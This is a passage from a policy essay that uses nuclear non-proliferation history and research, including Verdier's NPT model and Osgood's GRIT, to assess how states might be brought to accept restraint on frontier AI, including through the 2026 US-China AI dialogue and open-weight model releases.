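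Repeated threats would also lose their effect, because foreign users would start testing their services on Gemma or another alternative after the first threat. Some probably did so in October. Users with narrow needs wouldn't care much even about the first threat. Governments that rely on the newest models for cyber defence would care, although a pause in open releases would also slow some attackers.

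Because a pause would affect every country, Beijing is unlikely to order one over a single state's refusal to admit inspectors. The threat might be more believable if it backed a general demand, such as that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization adopt common safety rules by a set date. But then each member would be tempted to let the others comply, because it would get the model whether or not it complied.

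Kotasthane and colleagues describe a more practical arrangement, in which a developer sells hosted access to a new model first and publishes the weights six months later. Chinese-led groups could also offer their members technical assistance and help adapting models. Together with the October draft, the delayed release would let Beijing license a new model for a member's own servers during those six months while everyone else waited for the weights. A state that broke its promises would keep the copy it had but would be among the last to get the next one.

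Members' advantage could last much less than six months. It would end as soon as somebody elsewhere published an equally capable model or one member's copy leaked, and a leak becomes more likely as more ministries hold copies. Beijing could reduce the risk of a leak by keeping the model in Chinese-run data centres, but members would then again rely on access that a foreign government can end overnight.

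## Whether states accept restraint only in exchange for access

The fourth premise is that states accept restraint only in exchange for something. If that is wrong, other countries could still limit dangerous AI for their own reasons, even when a supplier has little left to trade. The NPT is the best test available because governments decided one by one whether to join, and researchers have compared early joiners with holdouts.

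### Why most countries went without the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Durable institution under fire* reports that nine states have them today, although more than 30 have explored the option. In Asterisk, Robichaud attributes the lower number to four things, none of which is access to civil nuclear technology: security guarantees from the superpowers, controls on nuclear exports, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against acquiring the weapons. He thinks the norm may have mattered most.

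In a 1996 essay, the political scientist Scott Sagan set out three competing explanations for why states seek nuclear weapons. Each gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty a different purpose. If states want the bomb for security, the treaty lets neighbours give it up together. If domestic politics drives the decision, the treaty strengthens the officials and parties who oppose a weapons programme. If governments care about prestige, the treaty turns the bomb from a sign of greatness into a sign of rule-breaking. None of these explanations requires states to receive reactors in exchange for restraint.

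### Verdier's study of who joined

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the NPT as a contract that the nuclear powers offered to everyone else. In his model, two rival states each consider building nuclear weapons, which would give the builder influence over the other. A state gives up the option if

**payment for joining + penalty for refusing ≥ intensity of the rivalry − cost of building the weapons**

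Suppose the weapons would cost 3. A state whose rivalry measures 4 needs payments and penalties totaling only 1, in any mix, while a state whose rivalry measures 8 needs a total of 5. Paying both states enough to persuade the second would waste money on the first, so Verdier expects the nuclear powers to offer modest terms to everyone, add private deals for harder cases, and exclude and punish the states that would cost too much to win over.

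He tested this on 157 countries, 151 of which ratified the treaty during the period studied. He estimated how various circumstances changed the rate at which countries that had not yet ratified did so.

| Circumstance | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| Defence guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
| Long-running rivalry with another state | −41% |
| US aid one standard deviation above average | +4% |
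| The years 1977–91, when nuclear suppliers were divided | −50% |

The security results are large, but the aid result is tiny and turns positive only when Verdier leaves out a measure of democracy. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford weapons, joined more slowly.

The 71 percent excludes the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin America, whose members joined the NPT more slowly than others. Verdier has no ready explanation for this. The NPT may have added less for them because many had already banned nuclear weapons from their region in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco.

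These figures don't show that access was worthless, because Verdier measured only American aid in general, not civil nuclear help. The figure for guarantees is also hard to interpret, since an ally may join because it feels safe or because its protector insists.

The period 1977–91 is the closest nuclear parallel to open-weight release. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium, but France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build enrichment and reprocessing plants for customers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for thirteen years. Countries outside the treaty could get more access with fewer concessions, and they joined at half the rate of the years before and after. But inspections were also weak in this period, and the United States put less pressure on India and Pakistan after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Comparing periods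 cannot show how much each of these factors contributed to the lower rate of joining.

Verdier's model also suggests which states would give up little by accepting restraint over AI. Laos has no plans to train a frontier model, so it would lose almost nothing by promising not to. A richer country with a serious rival and its own AI industry would give up far more, and its restraint would also be worth more to everybody else.

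### What civil nuclear help bought

The best evidence that Article IV helped persuade states to join the treaty comes from states that had little to give up. Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly, and joining gave them access to American fuel for research reactors they had or planned. Verdier thinks some of these countries would have accepted much less than the treaty offered, so access may only have led them to ratify sooner.

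When South Korea announced that it would buy a reprocessing plant from France, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor then under construction, and also promised to keep American troops in the country. South Korea dropped the purchase. Civil supply clearly gave Washington some leverage, but nobody can tell how much it would have achieved without the promise to keep troops there. Bell et al. (2023), summarising the historical research, list South Korea with West Germany, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries that American coercion or persuasion turned away from the bomb.

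Gibbons (2021) finds little evidence that two other suppliers, Russia and China, press customers to accept the strictest inspections. Egypt arranged help from both for its planned reactor at El Dabaa while refusing the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access.

Civil nuclear help can also make restraint less likely. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements that governments signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Suppliers may have helped countries that were already leaning towards a bomb, so the link may not be wholly causal. The same worry applies to AI, because a threatened state that receives chips or weights in return for restraint is better equipped to abandon that restraint later.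 Open release gives such a state the weights without requiring it to promise restraint.

### Superpower collusion

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that widespread non-proliferation was possible only if the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to coerce some states, and that they could sustain this coercion only because most states complied willingly under the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They support the theory with documents and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement reduced proliferation substantially, whereas earlier studies had found little effect.

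In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a collection of reviews, the historian Hal Brands argues that a state is more willing to stay non-nuclear if it expects the great powers to restrain its rivals too. Leopoldo Nuti, another historian, objects that the theory neglects the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear West Germany and to the rough equality of the superpowers' arsenals, which pushed both sides to stabilise Europe. His objection is more about why the superpowers cooperated than whether their cooperation worked.

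This research counts against the claim that states accept restraint only in exchange for access. It counts less against the broader claim that they accept restraint only in exchange for something. Many allies received protection, and Robichaud describes those arrangements as transactional. Protection stays scarce even when a developer publishes a model, because a company like Moonshot cannot promise to defend the governments that use Kimi K3.

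### Security from a rival's restraint

Some states wanted nothing from a supplier except that it restrain their rivals. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons quickly and easily but did not want to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run suspicious nuclear programmes outside the NPT, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other. They joined the treaty later in the decade, and Verdier finds that they received no special inducement to join.

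Kaplow (2014) sees an exchange at the core of many international agreements, in which each state forgoes something because the others do. Verdier's figures offer modest support for this view, since countries ratified faster when their neighbours had already done so. That result is statistically weaker than those for rivalry and guarantees.

In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to join an AI agreement, a good free model had reduced the gain from joining to 20, while the state valued what it would give up through restraint at 40. Suppose a hostile neighbour is building AI tools for attacking power grids, and the state would value the neighbour's restraint at 25. If the neighbour gives up the tools when the state joins, and only then, the gain rises to 45 and the state joins, even though no supplier has offered it anything more.

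Joining adds security only so far as the state's own membership changes the neighbour's behaviour.

| Chance of the neighbour's restraint if the state stays out | Chance if it joins | Security gained by joining | Total gain | Decision at a cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 25 | 45 | Joins |
| 10% | 95% | 21.25 | 41.25 | Joins |
| 60% | 90% | 7.5 | 27.5 | Stays out |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 20 | Stays out |

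The state joins only if its membership raises the chance of the neighbour's restraint by at least 80 percentage points. This is a demanding condition, but two rivals can come close to meeting it by agreeing that neither is bound until both have ratified. A treaty among many countries can similarly require a minimum number of ratifications before it takes effect. The NPT took effect only after three nuclear powers and forty other states had ratified it.

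Few recipient states are in this position when the danger comes from frontier AI. Togo would be safer if American and Chinese companies tested their models more carefully, but the two governments won't base that decision on what Togo signs. India and Pakistan, however, could affect each other's choices about AI in command systems, and the United States and China could affect each other's choices about almost every aspect of AI.

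Each party must also be able to check whether the others comply. A neighbour can hide hacking tools more easily than a reactor, and doubts about its compliance reduce the value of its promise. The two rivals would need something like the Argentine and Brazilian inspections, which would make restraint more burdensome.

A government that fears accidents at home can adopt safety rules without an international agreement. But those rules would not cover dangers that fall mostly on foreigners, which are the main reason for having one.

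### The US-China dialogue

In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to new official talks on AI, and neither traded technology to get them. Presidents Trump and Xi made the agreement during Trump's visit to Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round had taken place in Geneva in 2024. An analysis from Fudan University predicted that trade negotiators would run the new talks and focus on export controls and the governance of models.

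On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later, and the two governments published nearly identical commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Each side agreed to a dialogue on risks and benefits, and to a channel between the two governments for incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese text uses "AI", and it schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026".

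Neither side promised to test a model, report a particular kind of accident or limit what its companies build. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House document does not define an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

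Bessent described somewhat larger ambitions in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in control of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump, after agreeing to the alert system, said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

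Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite friction over chips. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global AI rules. Neither government seems to have published any result from the meeting by early December.

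So China agreed to limited cooperation without getting better access to American chips, and kept asking for more cooperation as that access got worse. Probably each side wants to hear about the other's accidents and can expect warnings only if it gives them. This is the security term in practice, between the two states best able to influence each other.

The hotline is weak evidence about more burdensome restraints, because it requires very little of either government and both can decide after the fact what counts as an incident. The September summit also covered other business, so the hotline could have been agreed in return for something other than access. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides extended their trade truce by two months and kept working towards lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods.

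### Promises of access and the case for giving first

A supplier that asks a state for restraint first and promises access later must convince the state that it will keep its promise. Once the state has opened its data centres or closed a research programme, the supplier has less reason to provide access.

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production, and the United States undertook to arrange two power reactors by a target date of 2003. The builders had barely laid foundations when the deal collapsed in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. Each side could point to something the other had not done. A longer-running grievance concerns the nuclear powers' promise in the NPT to pursue disarmament. Verdier judges that the United States and the Soviet Union never kept that promise.

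Doubt of this kind weakens a supplier's offer. In the example, before the good free model came out, joining gave the state 70 in extra civil value and took away 40. If the state thinks the supplier has only an even chance of delivering, the expected gain falls to 35, which is less than the 40 it would lose, so it refuses. It accepts only if it puts the chance above 57 percent. After Washington cut off Fable and Mythos without warning in June, some governments might put the chance lower than that.

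Publishing the weights removes this doubt, because the recipient has the model before anyone asks it for anything. It also shows some goodwill, and a government that has received something useful may be more willing to listen when the giver raises safety. But the recipient can then keep the model without agreeing to anything.

Delivery in instalments is a compromise. Suppose a supplier delivers the extra 70 in seven parts, each worth 10, and the state takes on its restraint in seven steps, giving up a little under 6 with each. If the supplier stops delivering, the state can stop too, and it has lost at most one step. This works for chips or hosted access, but not for open releases, which a supplier cannot limit to one country.

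### Osgood's theory of reciprocated concessions

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, developed the best-known argument for making the first concession in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called his method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces a small concession as part of a plan to reduce tension, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to respond however it chooses. The first side keeps enough strength to defend itself throughout. It makes a larger concession next if the rival responds, and otherwise tries a few more small ones before giving up.

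Supporters of the theory usually cite Kennedy's speech of June 1963, in which he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The Soviet Union responded with gestures of its own, and the two countries and Britain signed a ban on atmospheric tests that August. But when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, the United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

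Chinese open releases do not follow Osgood's method. Moonshot published K3 to win users, and neither the company nor Beijing announced it as a concession or invited other countries to respond with safety measures. Beijing could start doing so, for example by announcing that Chinese developers will keep publishing their best models as long as enough countries report serious AI accidents.

Free-riding would then be a problem, because this offer would go to more than a hundred countries, whereas Osgood had two rivals in mind. Suppose a state values continued releases at 15, the burden of reporting is 10, and its own decision changes the chance that releases continue by 5 percentage points. Its expected gain from reporting is 0.75, far less than the burden, so it would leave reporting to others. It would report out of self-interest only if its decision changed the chance by about 67 points, which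 might be true of India but not of Togo. States could still comply with a requirement that took almost no effort, such as naming a contact person.

Osgood's theory fits the United States and China much better, though the useful first concession there would be restraint rather than a gift of models. For example, one government could announce that for six months its developers will hold back the weights of models with strong hacking abilities, and invite the other to do the same. Each would quickly notice whether the other had responded, and neither could leave the restraint to a third country. If the other did not follow, the first mover would lose some users abroad, which is roughly the level of risk Osgood recommended.

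### Penalties as a substitute

In Verdier's condition, as in the AI example, a penalty for refusing has the same effect as a payment of the same size. When a good free model is available, the state gains 20 by joining but gives up 40. A tariff or a loss of aid that makes staying outside worse by 20 closes that gap, even if it has nothing to do with AI. A supplier with nothing left to offer may therefore still be able to obtain restraint by threatening a penalty.

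One advantage of penalties over payments is that they don't give countries a reason to start a project. Volpe warns that buying out sensitive nuclear programmes creates moral hazard, since a country may start one in order to be paid to stop. A government could do this more cheaply with AI by downloading K3, announcing a national frontier project built on it and waiting to be offered payment to stop.

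Penalties also hurt the country that imposes them, which loses trade and sometimes a partner. Verdier's results suggest that threats fade when suppliers stop cooperating, as they did after 1977. If the United States punished a state for refusing AI inspections, that state could turn to China for chips and credit, much as Egypt found suppliers that did not insist on the Additional Protocol. Penalties imposed by both the United States and China would be far harder to escape. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that superpower cooperation historically supported nuclear non-proliferation and that competition is now eroding it.

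Penalties can also strengthen alternative suppliers. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) argue that more American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. These commentators have an interest in discouraging curbs, but if they are right, some of the resulting chips and models would presumably reach the states that Washington wanted to influence.

The loss of legitimacy may be the hardest to reverse. *The Nuclear Club*, a history by Jonathan Hunt, describes how the diplomat Alfonso García Robles objected to the draft NPT in 1968. He considered the Treaty of Tlatelolco "far superior" because it did not discriminate between its members. The draft's supporters needed Latin American and African votes in the UN General Assembly, so they could not ignore him. States still complain about the NPT's unequal terms more than half a century later.

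An AI agreement enforced by penalties would meet the same objection, and the United States has made it easier to raise. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in September that America rejects any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Trump vowed at the November summit in Shenzhen to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Kenya could fairly ask why it should lose trade for refusing rules that the United States will not accept either.

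Resentment also affects how well restraint works. If being threatened makes the state count the burden of inspection as 50 instead of 40, the penalty has to rise from 20 to 30 to achieve the same result. A government that signs under threat may admit inspectors but tell them as little as possible, and a duty to report accidents depends heavily on people's willingness to report them. Penalties are better suited to a ban whose violation outsiders can detect, such as one on very large data centres, than to rules that need a government's active help.
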